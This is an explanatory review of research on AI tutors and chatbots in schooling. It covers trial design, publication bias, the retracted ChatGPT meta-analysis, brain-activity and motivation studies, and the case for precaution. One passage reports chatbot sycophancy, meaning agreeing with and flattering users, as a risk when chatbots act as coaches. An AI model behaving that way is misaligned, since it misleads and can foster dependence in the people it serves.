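Pupils may work harder with a tool because it is new, which may be one reason newcomers in the Khanmigo trial gained more than pupils in their second year with it.

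Longer trials of older tutoring software also tend to find smaller effects. Leite and colleagues report these averages:

| Length of programme | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Up to two weeks | 0.33 SD |
| Two weeks to three months | 0.45 SD |
| Three to six months | 0.23 SD |
| More than six months | 0.11 SD |

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's earlier review of maths software found a steeper fall in effect size, from 0.52 SD in short studies to 0.06 SD over a semester and −0.02 SD over a year or more. Novelty cannot account for all of the fall, because short trials are also more likely to use the researchers' own tests.

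Some tools seem to need time before they work. A trial of Cognitive Tutor that stopped after one year, or one of Eedi's platform that stopped after six months, would have missed the later gains.

Strohmaier and colleagues measured use in hours instead of months and found larger effects with more use. They estimate an effect of 0.39 SD for one hour, plus 0.14 SD for each doubling, which implies 0.81 SD for eight hours. At the rate measured for Khan Academy in American schools, eight hours of practice would produce a gain of about 0.04 SD. The gap suggests that the studies in their review mostly tested much narrower material than a year's maths.

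### What the comparison group did

A trial compares two experiences. If one group gets a chatbot that comments on its essays and the other gets no comments, the result combines the effect of the chatbot with the effect of feedback, which a teacher could also have given.

In Strohmaier and colleagues' analysis, the average effect was 0.68 SD when both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, but 0.09 SD when AI took the teacher's place. They take this as support for combining AI with teaching. The difference also fits a simpler explanation, that pupils who get something extra do better than pupils who do not. Only four studies tested AI in place of a teacher, and the margin of error for their average effect runs from −0.35 to 0.52 SD.

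Contractor and Reyes point out that some trials instead compare AI with another good way of learning, such as note-taking or a human tutor, which can make a useful tool look weak.

### Lost pupils

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they may not stay alike if pupils leave. In a hypothetical trial of a tool that has no effect, each group has 100 pupils, with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The comparison group loses 20 pupils at random. The tool group also loses 20 at random, plus ten weak pupils who gave up on the software and would have averaged 30. The 70 who remain average 52.9, so the tool appears to have raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations.

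The Ghanaian trial of Rori had roughly those rates of loss, though Henkel and colleagues reduced this error by comparing each pupil's progress.

The What Works Clearinghouse sets limits on how many pupils a trial can lose overall and how much the loss can differ between groups. Of the 18 trials that Leite and colleagues pooled, only nine reported how many pupils they lost, and eight gave the figure for each group. Three of those eight exceeded the limits. Their average effect was 0.26 SD, compared with 0.21 SD in the five that stayed within them. That difference is too small, and based on too few trials, to show that losing pupils inflated the results.

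### Turning standard deviations into months

Companies and research organisations often convert effect sizes into months of learning. Four conversions used for the tools in earlier sections do not even put the effects in the right order:

| Result | Reported as | At the English rate | At the American seventh-grade rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, Arizona: 0.11 SD | Three months | 1.3 months | 3.3 months |
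| Adaptive problem order, Taipei: 0.15 SD | Six to nine months | 1.8 months | 4.5 months |
| Eedi's platform after a year: 0.17 SD | Two months | 2.0 months | 5.1 months |
| Gemini lessons, Sierra Leone: 0.258 SD | More than a year | 3.0 months | 7.7 months |

Researchers convert an effect into months or years of learning by dividing it by the progress that pupils normally make in a month or a year, so the result depends on which pupils' progress they use. The English scale counts 0.17 SD as two months, which implies that pupils gain about 1 SD a year. American seventh-graders gain about 0.30 SD a year on standardised tests, or 0.033 SD for each month of a nine-month school year. Accelerate's conversion for Goblins, which Barshay reports, uses nearly the same rate as the American figure.

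Chung and colleagues' conversion for Taipei implies that pupils gain about 0.2 SD a year. The 0.258 SD gain in Sierra Leone equals more than a year of learning only if pupils there typically progress by less than 0.258 SD a year. The same effect converts to more months of learning where schools teach less and pupils progress more slowly, so it looks more impressive there.

The test is another problem, because estimates of yearly progress usually come from broad tests and the Taipei exam was narrow. Pupils who never take a programming course make almost no progress in Python in a year, so on that scale even a poor course would count as several years of progress.

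A fairer conversion compares pupils' progress with that of the trial's own comparison group. In Rajasthan, for example, Mindspark was found to increase progress in maths by about half. This method needs no outside table, but the baseline and final tests must use the same scale.

### Unpublished results

Researchers and journals are less likely to publish trials that find no significant effect, and when the trials are small, this can make a weak tool look strong. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of 165 pupils each, and the tool's true effect is 0.10 SD. With so few pupils, a measured effect has to reach 0.31 SD to count as significant. About nine of the trials would reach that threshold by chance, and their average measured effect would be 0.38 SD. If journals published only those nine, a reviewer who pooled them correctly would conclude that the tool was almost four times as effective as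 it is.

Statisticians can look for signs that disappointing trials are missing from the published record. If all trials are published, the results of small ones scatter evenly around the average, but if the disappointing ones are missing, the small trials that remain show larger effects than the big ones. Researchers can then estimate what the average would have been with the missing trials included. *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* (2021) surveyed five years of reviews in two leading education journals and found that most made no such adjustment.

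*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) reports a significant lopsidedness in two of its three groups of outcomes, a warning sign that null results may be missing, but still presents its main conclusions as safe. One reason it gives is that it would take 4,583 unpublished null results to cancel the effect on "qualification", which covers knowledge and skills. That number concerns whether the effect is above zero, and the average could still be several times too high.

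The pattern does not hold everywhere. In Leite and colleagues' review, effects were larger in dissertations (0.63 SD) than in journals (0.19 SD), but only seven results came from dissertations.

### The meta-analyses of ChatGPT

Several meta-analyses have reported very large effects of ChatGPT and similar tools on learning. Wang and Fan (2025) reported 0.87 SD from 51 studies, and Deng and colleagues (2025) reported 0.70 SD from 62. Cecilia Zhang's *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* reported 1.19 SD from 52 studies of generative AI. An effect of 0.87 SD would move an average student to the 81st percentile, a much larger gain than human tutors achieve in a typical trial.

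Wang and Fan's paper appeared in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025. According to GovTech, it suggested that governments could introduce policies to bring ChatGPT into schools and universities. Six days later, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. Once they allowed for unpublished results, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence of a benefit disappeared. Strohmaier and colleagues put the adjusted effect on learning at 0.37 standard deviations.

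Other critics found mistakes in the numbers that Wang and Fan had copied from the original studies. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, they wrote that two weeks of correspondence had not resolved the problems, and they asked the journal to consider a retraction. The editors retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after it appeared, because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", which they did not list. By then researchers had cited the paper hundreds of times, as Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh notes in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

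Even with correct arithmetic, the result would be unreliable, because many of the underlying studies could not answer the question. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the articles pooled by Wang and Fan and by Deng and colleagues. Wang and Fan's 51 articles included a duplicate, a retracted article, one with no comparison group, and one that was itself a meta-analysis. The two reviews also shared 31 articles, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

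For each study, Lawson and colleagues checked whether the two groups had the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the test and the same amount of time. They counted studies of motivation and attitudes as well as learning.

| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | 63 | 46 |
| Groups clearly matched on all three points | 6 | 3 |
| Groups clearly different on at least one | 20 | 17 |
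| Too little information to tell | 37 | 26 |
| ChatGPT group could use it in the final test | 7 | 8 |
| Unaided, direct measure of learning | 41 | 28 |

In one of the studies that allowed ChatGPT in the final test, students translated a text with its help while the comparison group translated without it. The result shows that ChatGPT can translate, but not whether the students learned to. When the two groups in a study were clearly taught differently, the difference nearly always favoured the ChatGPT group. For example, its students might get feedback while the comparison group got none.

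Many of these studies have flawed designs, and many others are reported too vaguely to judge. Deng and colleagues included 27 comparisons in which ChatGPT users did significantly better on an unaided measure. Lawson and colleagues found only one with clearly matched groups and could not classify 15 others, some of which may have been sound. Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, had already audited some of the same studies and found that few both described the two groups properly and used a valid measure of learning. They warn that the pooled effects could be too low as well as too high.

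Patrick O'Neill's 2026 audit of 14 meta-analyses of AI in education found serious problems in all of them. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* similarly criticizes overstated claims and attributes much of the problem to the choice of outcome measures.

The broadest reanalysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* by Bartoš and colleagues, combined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, including studies of AI from before ChatGPT. The average effect fell to about a third of its original size after they adjusted for unpublished results. Strohmaier and colleagues also cite a 2026 review by Boolzen and colleagues of generative AI in science, technology, engineering and maths.

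| Review | Average effect | After adjusting for unpublished results |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Fan, ChatGPT (retracted) | 0.87 SD | 0.37 SD |
| Bartoš and colleagues, all AI | About 0.6 SD | 0.20 SD (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Boolzen and colleagues, science and maths | | 0.08 SD |
| Strohmaier and colleagues, maths | 0.52 SD | 0.50 SD (0.00 to 0.72) |

Strohmaier and colleagues' review is the most careful of the favourable ones. They found weak evidence against publication bias in their 37 studies, though the range of plausible effects after adjustment still extends to zero. About a third of the studies involved university students or other adults, and the average study had only 164 participants. They have also corrected the review since it first appeared, which most journals have no routine way to do. In the November 2026 version they removed two studies, one because they had misjudged its comparison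 group and one because it had reused another team's data without disclosing it. They also added five new studies, and the average effect fell from 0.57 to 0.52 SD.

A school cannot predict its own results from any of the averages. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9 SD, a range that runs from serious harm to very large gains. The studies differ too much in tool, task, age and test for one average to describe them. Researchers can learn more from the best individual trials, most of which found effects far below 0.5 SD on standardised tests.

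### Models that change before the results appear

Harrison and colleagues call an AI tutor a "moving intervention" because the model, the interface and the way teachers use it can all change between the start of a trial and its publication. Khan Academy changed how Khanmigo opened during the Tennessee trial and redesigned it afterwards, so the two-year result averages versions that pupils no longer use. Reviews go out of date even faster. Strohmaier and colleagues mention one from February 2025 that discussed weaknesses in ChatGPT's maths that later models had mostly overcome.

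Better models have not yet produced clearly better results in these reviews. Strohmaier and colleagues could not tell whether studies with newer technology found larger effects, and Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference between studies from before and after 2023. Differences in tests and comparison groups could easily hide an improvement.

How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on what caused it. Harrison and colleagues suggest that models and interfaces change quickly, functions such as feedback and adaptive practice change more slowly, and the teaching ideas behind them change least. GPT-4's error rate on maths problems in 2023 is a poor guide to today's tutors. Findings that pupils copy answers when a chatbot offers them, or ignore a tutor that waits for a question, should last longer because this behaviour has more to do with the pupils than with the model.

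### The case for quick, repeated trials

A short randomised trial can show that a particular version of a tool caused a difference on a particular test. It works especially well for comparing two versions of the same software, as NUMI's trial did in a single lesson. A large short trial can also rule out a big immediate gain. The Turkish trial assigned classes at random, so four sessions were enough to show that high practice marks can go with lower exam marks.

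Harrison and colleagues want schools and developers to run many such trials, with software handling the random assignment and the analysis. One trial would give a provisional result, later ones would check whether it recurs with other pupils and newer versions, and researchers would then study the full range of results. Pooling the trials would also make up for their small size. Ten trials of 300 pupils include 3,000 in total, enough to detect an effect of 0.10 SD if the tool's effect is similar in each.

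Harrison and colleagues have a stake in this approach, since WhatWorked Education runs such trials and Medly paid for the one they use as their example. Their argument is still sound for chance errors, which tend to cancel out over many trials. But if all ten trials used a narrow test on the last day, the pooled result would be a very precise estimate of the immediate effect on that kind of test, not of the effect on broader or lasting learning.

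Repeated trials would therefore need common rules. Harrison and colleagues recommend using the same main outcomes across trials, having tests marked independently, and recording the software version. Publishing every result, as Accelerate has promised to do, would matter just as much.

Even a four-week trial can have a long follow-up if researchers obtain pupils' later scores from school records, as they did for ASSISTments. But four half-hour sessions would probably change a state test score by much less than 0.05 SD, and a trial without a baseline test needs about 12,500 pupils to detect even 0.05 SD. Finding out what a year of AI tutoring does to children will take a year-long trial.

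## Whether harm to children's development has been shown

Years of AI use could affect children in ways that test scores don't measure. Critics worry that pupils will reason less well, lose interest in learning or spend less time with other people. The most prominent warning came in January 2026, when Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world* concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits". Fortune (2026) lists "cognitive atrophy", "artificial intimacy" and the loss of trust between people among those risks, and quotes a teacher who told the researchers that students can no longer reason or solve problems.

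### What would count as harm to development

A pupil who copies a week of fractions homework and then fails the fractions test has missed some learning. The Turkish and Chinese studies measured losses of that kind, which a pupil may be able to make up later. Harm to development would go beyond the practised topic and affect attention, self-control, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, language, motivation or relationships.

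Showing harm to children's development requires a comparison group, because children change quickly even without AI. A nine-year-old normally gets better at planning and reasoning over a year, so a harmful tool might only slow that growth. Researchers would notice the slowdown only by comparing children who used the tool with similar children who did not. A teacher who finds this year's class worse at concentrating cannot tell whether chatbots, phones or the pandemic caused it.

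To count as harm to development, the effect also has to last after children stop using the tool. Someone using a calculator does less mental arithmetic at the time, but may do it just as well without one a week later.

"Atrophy" means losing an ability one already has, so it is a stronger claim than missed learning. Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) describes Brookings' proposed mechanism as a "doom loop", in which pupils hand more and more of their thinking to AI and their abilities decline. Rebecca Winthrop, who co-wrote the Brookings report, argues that children who get answers from AI do not learn to judge an argument or tell truth from fiction, because they never engage with the material.

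To test for such a loop, researchers would measure pupils' reasoning and AI use several times over a few years. If the loop exists, heavy use should predict weaker reasoning later, and weaker reasoning should predict heavier use. Strömberg and colleagues' study of Chinese pupils comes closest, and its AI users seemed to hand over enough homework to fit the first half of the loop. But the study measured school marks, which depend on knowing the syllabus, and didn't test reasoning separately. Nobody could have followed children for much longer, because ChatGPT is only four years old.

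### Brain activity while writing an essay

The best-known evidence about the brain comes from adults. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) studied people writing essays on topics from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Walker and colleagues describe the participants as 55 undergraduates, postgraduates and university staff. The analysis covers 54 of them, in three groups of 18. One group could use ChatGPT, another could use a search engine, and the third had no tools. Participants had 20 minutes for each essay, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns*.

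Each participant used the same tool, or none, for three sessions. Eighteen then returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided could use it. The study took four months.

The researchers recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. They calculated "connectivity", a statistical measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are linked. Kosmyna told WBUR (2025) that it shows which areas of the brain communicate with each other and how much. Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the group without tools, weaker in the search-engine group and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

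Participants also tried to quote from the essays they had written. About 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group (83 percent) could not, compared with about two of 18 (11 percent) in each of the other groups. That gap is too large to be chance. It shows that people remember little of a text that a chatbot helped them write, so teachers have reason not to accept such an essay as proof of learning.

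It is much less clear that ChatGPT weakened anyone's thinking. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that reciting one sentence is a poor measure of learning and that understanding the essay's argument matters more. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers. Stanković and colleagues also point out that the search-engine group could quote as well as the group without tools. If relying on outside help built up a "cognitive debt", as the study's subtitle suggests, the search-engine group should have done somewhat worse.

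The brain recordings have more serious problems:

- The groups were small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the design needed about 159 people. With 18 in each group, a comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 SD.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. With the usual 5 percent threshold, about 50 of them would look significant even if the groups did not differ at all. The paper mentions a correction for this but does not explain it well enough for others to check.
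- The paper counts a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer such connections may still have had plenty of activity. In the beta band, one of the frequency ranges in the recordings, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the group without tools.
- Weaker connectivity does not have to mean less thinking. It could reflect a different way of working, shifts of attention or lower motivation.

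Only the fourth session tested whether any effect lasted. People who had used ChatGPT in earlier sessions and now wrote without tools had reduced brain connectivity in two frequency ranges, which Kosmyna and colleagues read as a sign of under-engagement. But the session had only 18 people, and they wrote on topics they had already written about. A fair test would have included people who returned to a familiar topic with the same tool as before, or again with none. The paper also gives opposite results in two places for how accurately people quoted in this session.

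Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) are more careful about their study than much of the discussion of it. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, they ask journalists not to use words such as "brain rot", "harm" and "damage", because the paper does not use them. They expect other teams to test different tasks and people. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment.

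A German experiment by Stadler and colleagues (2024), summarised by Walker and colleagues, measured reasoning more directly. In it, 91 university students researched a scientific topic for 20 minutes with either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote recommendations. The ChatGPT users found the work less demanding but reasoned and argued less well. This is good evidence that a chatbot can lower the quality of a piece of work. The study does not show whether the effect lasted, because it consisted of a single session and did not test the students later without the chatbot.

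### Teenagers' planning and self-control

Executive functions are the mental skills people use to plan, hold information in mind, resist impulses and switch between tasks. *AI Chatbots and Cognitive Control* (Pergantis, Bamicha and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Klarin and colleagues as the first to examine these skills alongside teenagers' use of chatbots for schoolwork, and reports that teenagers with weaker executive functions benefited from chatbots when completing tasks.

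That finding shows why surveys of this kind are hard to interpret. Teenagers who struggle to plan an essay have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 teenagers have trouble planning, and that 60 percent of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with 30 percent of the other 700. Then 180 of the 390 heavy users, or 46 percent, would have planning problems, compared with 20 percent of the 610 light users. Heavy users would be more than twice as likely to have planning problems, even though the chatbot had not changed anyone's planning.

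Differences in motivation may also exist before pupils use AI. *How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use* (2026), a large survey of Mexican high school students, found that students with different motivations used AI in different ways, and that the pattern varied between school subjects. So if a survey found that bored pupils copied more answers, it would not show that copying had made them bored.

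In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), a survey of humanities and social science students, 65 percent said AI had increased their motivation for active learning, 22 percent noticed almost no change and 13 percent said it had fallen. But people are poor judges of such effects. The English pupils in Kreijkes and colleagues' experiment preferred the chatbot to taking notes but learned less from it.

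*Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) reports interviews with students in introductory programming courses. Five described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI, and one expected to fail the course without it. Another avoided heavy use to stay confident. Some students' confidence was unaffected, or grew when they saw what AI could not do. The five accounts are a good reason to study dependence in younger pupils, but a student who feels lost without AI may already have been a weak programmer.

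### Experiments in which reasoning improved

One randomised trial, *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* (Kao, Grant and Woltering, 2025), found that AI improved school pupils' reasoning. The researchers divided 90 tenth-graders at a Taiwanese high school into three groups. One group did science inquiry activities with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asked them questions and commented on their reasoning. Another did inquiry activities with feedback from classmates instead of AI. The third had neither.

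Pupils who used the AI gained more in scientific argument and critical thinking than the other two groups. They also reported more confidence in their abilities and more mental engagement. The groups did not differ significantly in metacognitive self-regulation, the habit of planning and checking one's own thinking.

Kao and colleagues' result contradicts any general claim that AI use weakens reasoning, and it is stronger evidence because the comparison group received peer feedback rather than nothing. But with about 30 pupils in each group, even a trial with good baseline tests can reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 SD or larger. The trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline in self-regulation, and the statistically significant gains are probably overestimates, as they tend to be in small trials. Pupils were tested only before and after the activities, so the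 gains might also have faded within weeks.

How freely students can use a chatbot seems to matter. In a Spanish experiment by Rotter and colleagues (2026), which Walker and colleagues include, 105 university students did three reading tasks. Some had a chatbot throughout, some had one that an algorithm switched on only at certain moments, and some had none. Students with the controlled chatbot scored higher and judged their own understanding more accurately than those with unlimited access, but they did not do significantly better than students with no chatbot.

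Pergantis and colleagues reviewed ten studies of chatbots and executive functions, published between 2021 and 2024, and found mostly positive effects. The review is weak evidence of benefit because it set out to examine how chatbots could strengthen these skills, it included studies of stress, anxiety and depression alongside studies of memory and attention, and many of the samples were small. One of the more relevant studies found that four weeks with an app made for people with symptoms of attention deficit improved their concentration and memory, but such an app has little in common with a chatbot that does a pupil's homework.

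### Less talk with adults in the early years

For children under five, the main worry is that time with a device replaces conversation with parents and carers. Young children learn language largely by talking with people who respond to them. Çeri and Yılmaz make this argument about AI, but most of their evidence concerns older screen media such as television.

A pooled analysis of 38 studies found that children who used screens more had lower language scores (a correlation of −0.14, with a margin of error from −0.18 to −0.10). A child whose screen use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.14 standard deviations below average in language. Differences in screen use account for only about 2 percent of the variation in language scores. A study that followed children for 13 months found that those who spent more than two hours a day on screens later had more attention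 problems than the others.

Some of these links may not be causal. Parents who work long hours or are ill may rely more on television and also have less time to talk with their children. Following the same children over time helps, but family circumstances affect them throughout the study. Çeri and Yılmaz say the effects vary with what children watch and whether an adult watches with them.

Television is also a poor guide to software that asks questions and responds to the answers. Xu and colleagues' experiment with a smart speaker is more direct evidence. Children talked less with a speaker that asked questions than with an adult who did, which supports the worry, but slightly more than with an adult who only read aloud. The speaker would therefore reduce talk if it replaced a parent who discusses the book, but could increase it where the parent only reads aloud or nobody reads at all. Xu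 and colleagues measured talk only during the story, so their experiment cannot show whether families talk less during the rest of the day.

Çeri and Yılmaz accept that AI can help under some conditions, for example when a session has a time limit and a goal, and a parent or teacher takes part. Zeng and colleagues' trial in Chinese kindergartens fits that view, since children gained most when a parent and a robot read with them. Çeri and Yılmaz also note that parents' own use of devices can crowd out conversation, an effect that measuring only the child's screen time would miss.

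### Motivation when teachers use AI

The strongest experiment on motivation tested an AI assistant for teachers. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned teachers in a chain of private Turkish schools either to get the assistant or to carry on as usual. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* also describes the trial, which ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in grades five to twelve. The assistant was based on ChatGPT and adapted to the national curriculum, and teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

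Pupils whose teachers had the AI assistant scored 0.11 SD lower on intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the subject for its own sake. They rated their classes as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. That difference would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. The difference was larger among pupils whose teachers had already used AI heavily before the trial. Nobody told the pupils that their teachers were using AI, so a dislike of AI cannot easily explain the result.

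Average exam scores did not change, but both scores and confidence fell among pupils of lower-performing teachers. The researchers identified these teachers by their pupils' earlier marks. The exams were set outside the school, so teachers' marking could not have caused the drop in scores.

Sungu suspects that teachers used the AI's materials with few changes and lost their personal style, which made lessons duller. Stronger teachers may have treated the same output as a first draft. Walker and colleagues report from the tool's records that teachers mostly accepted the materials with minimal revision, which supports the first part of this explanation. But nobody observed the lessons or analysed the materials, so the explanation remains a guess.

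Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so Sungu thinks the trial may understate the effect of relying on AI. The result could also mean that this particular assistant was the problem, and that teachers who choose their own tools do better. Either way, the pupils' lower motivation is a real effect, and motivation matters beyond one topic. Nobody measured whether it recovered after the trial.

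Some studies found gains in pupils' engagement or enjoyment. In an American trial by Lim and colleagues (2026), 874 teachers using ASSISTments got either its standard reports on pupils' work or reports with AI summaries. Pupils whose teachers had the summaries started and finished more assignments, though their scores did not improve. The result does not apply directly to AI tutors, because these pupils did not use the AI themselves. In a German study by Becker and colleagues (2025), 273 ninth-graders solved a physics problem with a chatbot, with hints given in stages, or with a textbook page. The study found that both the chatbot and the hints made the work feel less demanding and more enjoyable than the textbook did. Staged hints do not need a language model, so the benefit may have come from getting help at all.

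### Companions and tutors

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend or confidant, and Brookings calls attachment to one "artificial intimacy". Çeri and Yılmaz argue that a child who treats a chatbot as a friend may get less practice at reading other people's feelings, settling disagreements and coping with responses they cannot control. They base this partly on a study of preteens at an outdoor camp and studies of robots for children with autism, and they acknowledge that they are applying these findings to younger children by analogy.

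Experiments with university students found some benefits. Walker and colleagues describe two:

| | Chan and colleagues (2026) | Cachia and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 134 | 486, at three American institutions |
| Tool | A companion that discussed the student's personal problems | Flourish, a well-being app with coaching conversations |
| Length | Two weeks | Six weeks |
| Comparison | Writing a journal without AI | No app |
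| Benefits | More confidence in social situations | More resilience and sense of belonging, less loneliness |
| No clear benefit | Mixed results for mood and other social skills | Depression, anxiety and stress |

Neither experiment resolves the main worry about children, who may use a companion for years and have not yet learned to manage friendships. Students in the Cachia trial also knew whether they had the app, and people who expect help often report feeling better.

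Surveys alone cannot show whether AI companions make teenagers lonelier. Lonely teenagers are more likely to look for company in a chatbot, so companion users would probably be lonelier than other teenagers even if companions had no effect. To learn more, researchers would have to measure teenagers' loneliness before they start using a companion and again several months later, and compare the change with that of equally lonely teenagers who did not start.

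Potel and Kumashiro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, found that chatbots made for coaching increased motivation in the short term, but their lasting effects were inconsistent. They name sycophancy (chatbots' tendency to agree with users and flatter them) and emotional dependence as risks of using a general chatbot as a coach. Hardly any studies have measured the effects of using general chatbots this way.

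A tutor differs from a companion in its purpose and in how much pupils use it. A tutor's conversation is about a problem and ends when the pupil can solve it. Pupils in the Tennessee trial wrote to Khanmigo too rarely to become very attached to it. A study showing that companions make children lonelier would therefore be weak evidence about AI tutors, and the good results with students do not show that tutors are socially harmless. Walker and colleagues make the same point about the well-being apps.

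General chatbots blur the distinction, because a teenager can ask the same chatbot about homework and about a quarrel with a friend. Schools that provide an AI tutor can limit it to schoolwork, but they have little control over the chatbots pupils use at home.

AI could also affect relationships by replacing classmates. In an American experiment by Gardella and colleagues (2026), 22 university students who were novice or intermediate programmers had more positive emotional experiences working with another person than with GitHub Copilot, an AI that writes code. Children might lose some of these positive experiences if a school replaced pair work with individual chat sessions, but the experiment was too small to estimate how much.

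### How strong the evidence is for each claim

The claims about harm differ greatly in the kind of evidence behind them.

| Claimed harm | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils become less motivated when their teachers rely on AI | Sungu and colleagues, 2,816 pupils | Shown by experiment over ten weeks, lasting effect unknown |
| People remember less of an essay written with ChatGPT | Kosmyna and colleagues, 54 adults | Shown by experiment in adults, inferred for children |
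| People reason less well while using a chatbot | Stadler and colleagues, 91 university students | Shown by experiment in adults, inferred for children |
| Chatbot use weakens teenagers' planning and self-control | Klarin and colleagues' study of teenagers | Correlated at most, and the cause may run the other way |
| Young children's language suffers because they talk less with adults | 38 studies of screen use | Correlated for screens, inferred for AI |
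| AI companions harm children's social skills | Çeri and Yılmaz's argument from other age groups and robots | Inferred, with some evidence of benefit in students |
| AI causes lasting "cognitive atrophy" in children | Interviews, expert opinion and the studies of missed learning | Asserted |

The table omits the losses in unaided test scores in Turkey because they concern school topics that pupils had practised. These losses do support the mechanism behind several of the claims, since pupils who let AI do their thinking learn less of what the practice was meant to teach. Nobody has tested whether many years of this would weaken general reasoning.

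None of these studies fully meets the standard for developmental harm. Sungu and colleagues' trial comes closest, because it used random assignment, involved children and measured motivation, which is broader than a school topic. To meet the standard, it would also have had to measure motivation again after teachers stopped using the assistant.

### The case for precaution

Brookings researchers did not wait for that kind of proof before carrying out what they call a "premortem", which means imagining how something could fail while there is still time to prevent it. They consulted more than 500 pupils, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists in 50 countries, reviewed over 400 studies, and ran a Delphi panel, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

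Brookings bases its main argument on the kind of harm AI could do, rather than on how much harm has been measured. If AI weakens children's basic ability to learn, or their trust in teachers, they will be unable to use the benefits it offers. Brookings began the work in September 2024 instead of waiting a decade to study the results. By then, a child who started school when ChatGPT came out would be close to leaving, and most families and schools cannot easily undo ten years of weaker practice.

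This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but the report's method cannot show how likely the harms are. Asking hundreds of people what could go wrong produces a long list of possible harms, some of them real. The National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a review by William Penuel of the University of Colorado Boulder. Penuel praises the Brookings report's breadth but criticises it for not systematically weighing evidence by quality or type. A teacher's impression that pupils can't think and a trial with a thousand pupils are both useful, but only the trial can separate the effect of AI from other changes in pupils' lives.

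Brookings' own wording is more cautious than "cognitive atrophy" suggests. Its report *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026) calls the risks "potential" and ties its conclusion to how AI is currently developing and being used. It also recommends tools that "teach, not tell", so Brookings does not oppose AI tutors as such. Its advice fits the evidence best for general chatbots that do pupils' homework, where the studies found actual losses.

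The argument against precaution is that an untested harm has not been shown, and that refusing a useful tool deprives pupils of its benefits. Pupils in Sierra Leone made large gains in maths from eight weeks of lessons with Gemini. They would have missed those gains if their government had banned AI in schools until researchers could rule out every effect on development, and the harm the ban was meant to prevent might not exist. The argument is weaker where the measured benefits are small, as in Eedi's 2026 trial, because pupils lose less by waiting.

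The lack of evidence of harm does not show that AI is safe. Trials that measure only maths scores cannot detect harm to motivation or friendships. Of the 52 studies in Walker and colleagues' review, only 11 measured social or emotional outcomes, and the ones on well-being apps involved university students. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on how routine use of AI for learning affects pupils socially or emotionally.

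Small harms would also be easy to miss. Suppose that using AI for schoolwork slowed the growth of pupils' reasoning by 0.05 SD a year. If the loss built up steadily, it could reach 0.5 SD after ten years, which would be serious. But most of the trials so far could not detect a single year's loss, or a yearly benefit of the same size.

The case for caution is strongest for the youngest children, because they depend most on talking with adults and researchers have hardly tested AI tutors with them. It is weaker for a teenager who uses an AI maths tutor for half an hour a week in a classroom, where a teacher can see what is happening and the school can stop using the software.

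Caution is also a reason to measure these outcomes now. Becky Francis of the Education Endowment Foundation says there are significant gaps in what is known about AI's effect on learning, particularly the possible risks to knowledge retention and critical thinking. In the trials the foundation plans for 2027, the longest delay before a test is about three weeks. Researchers running large, year-long school trials, such as the one Eedi began in September 2026, could add a general reasoning test and a motivation questionnaire at the start and end, and test the same pupils again a year later.
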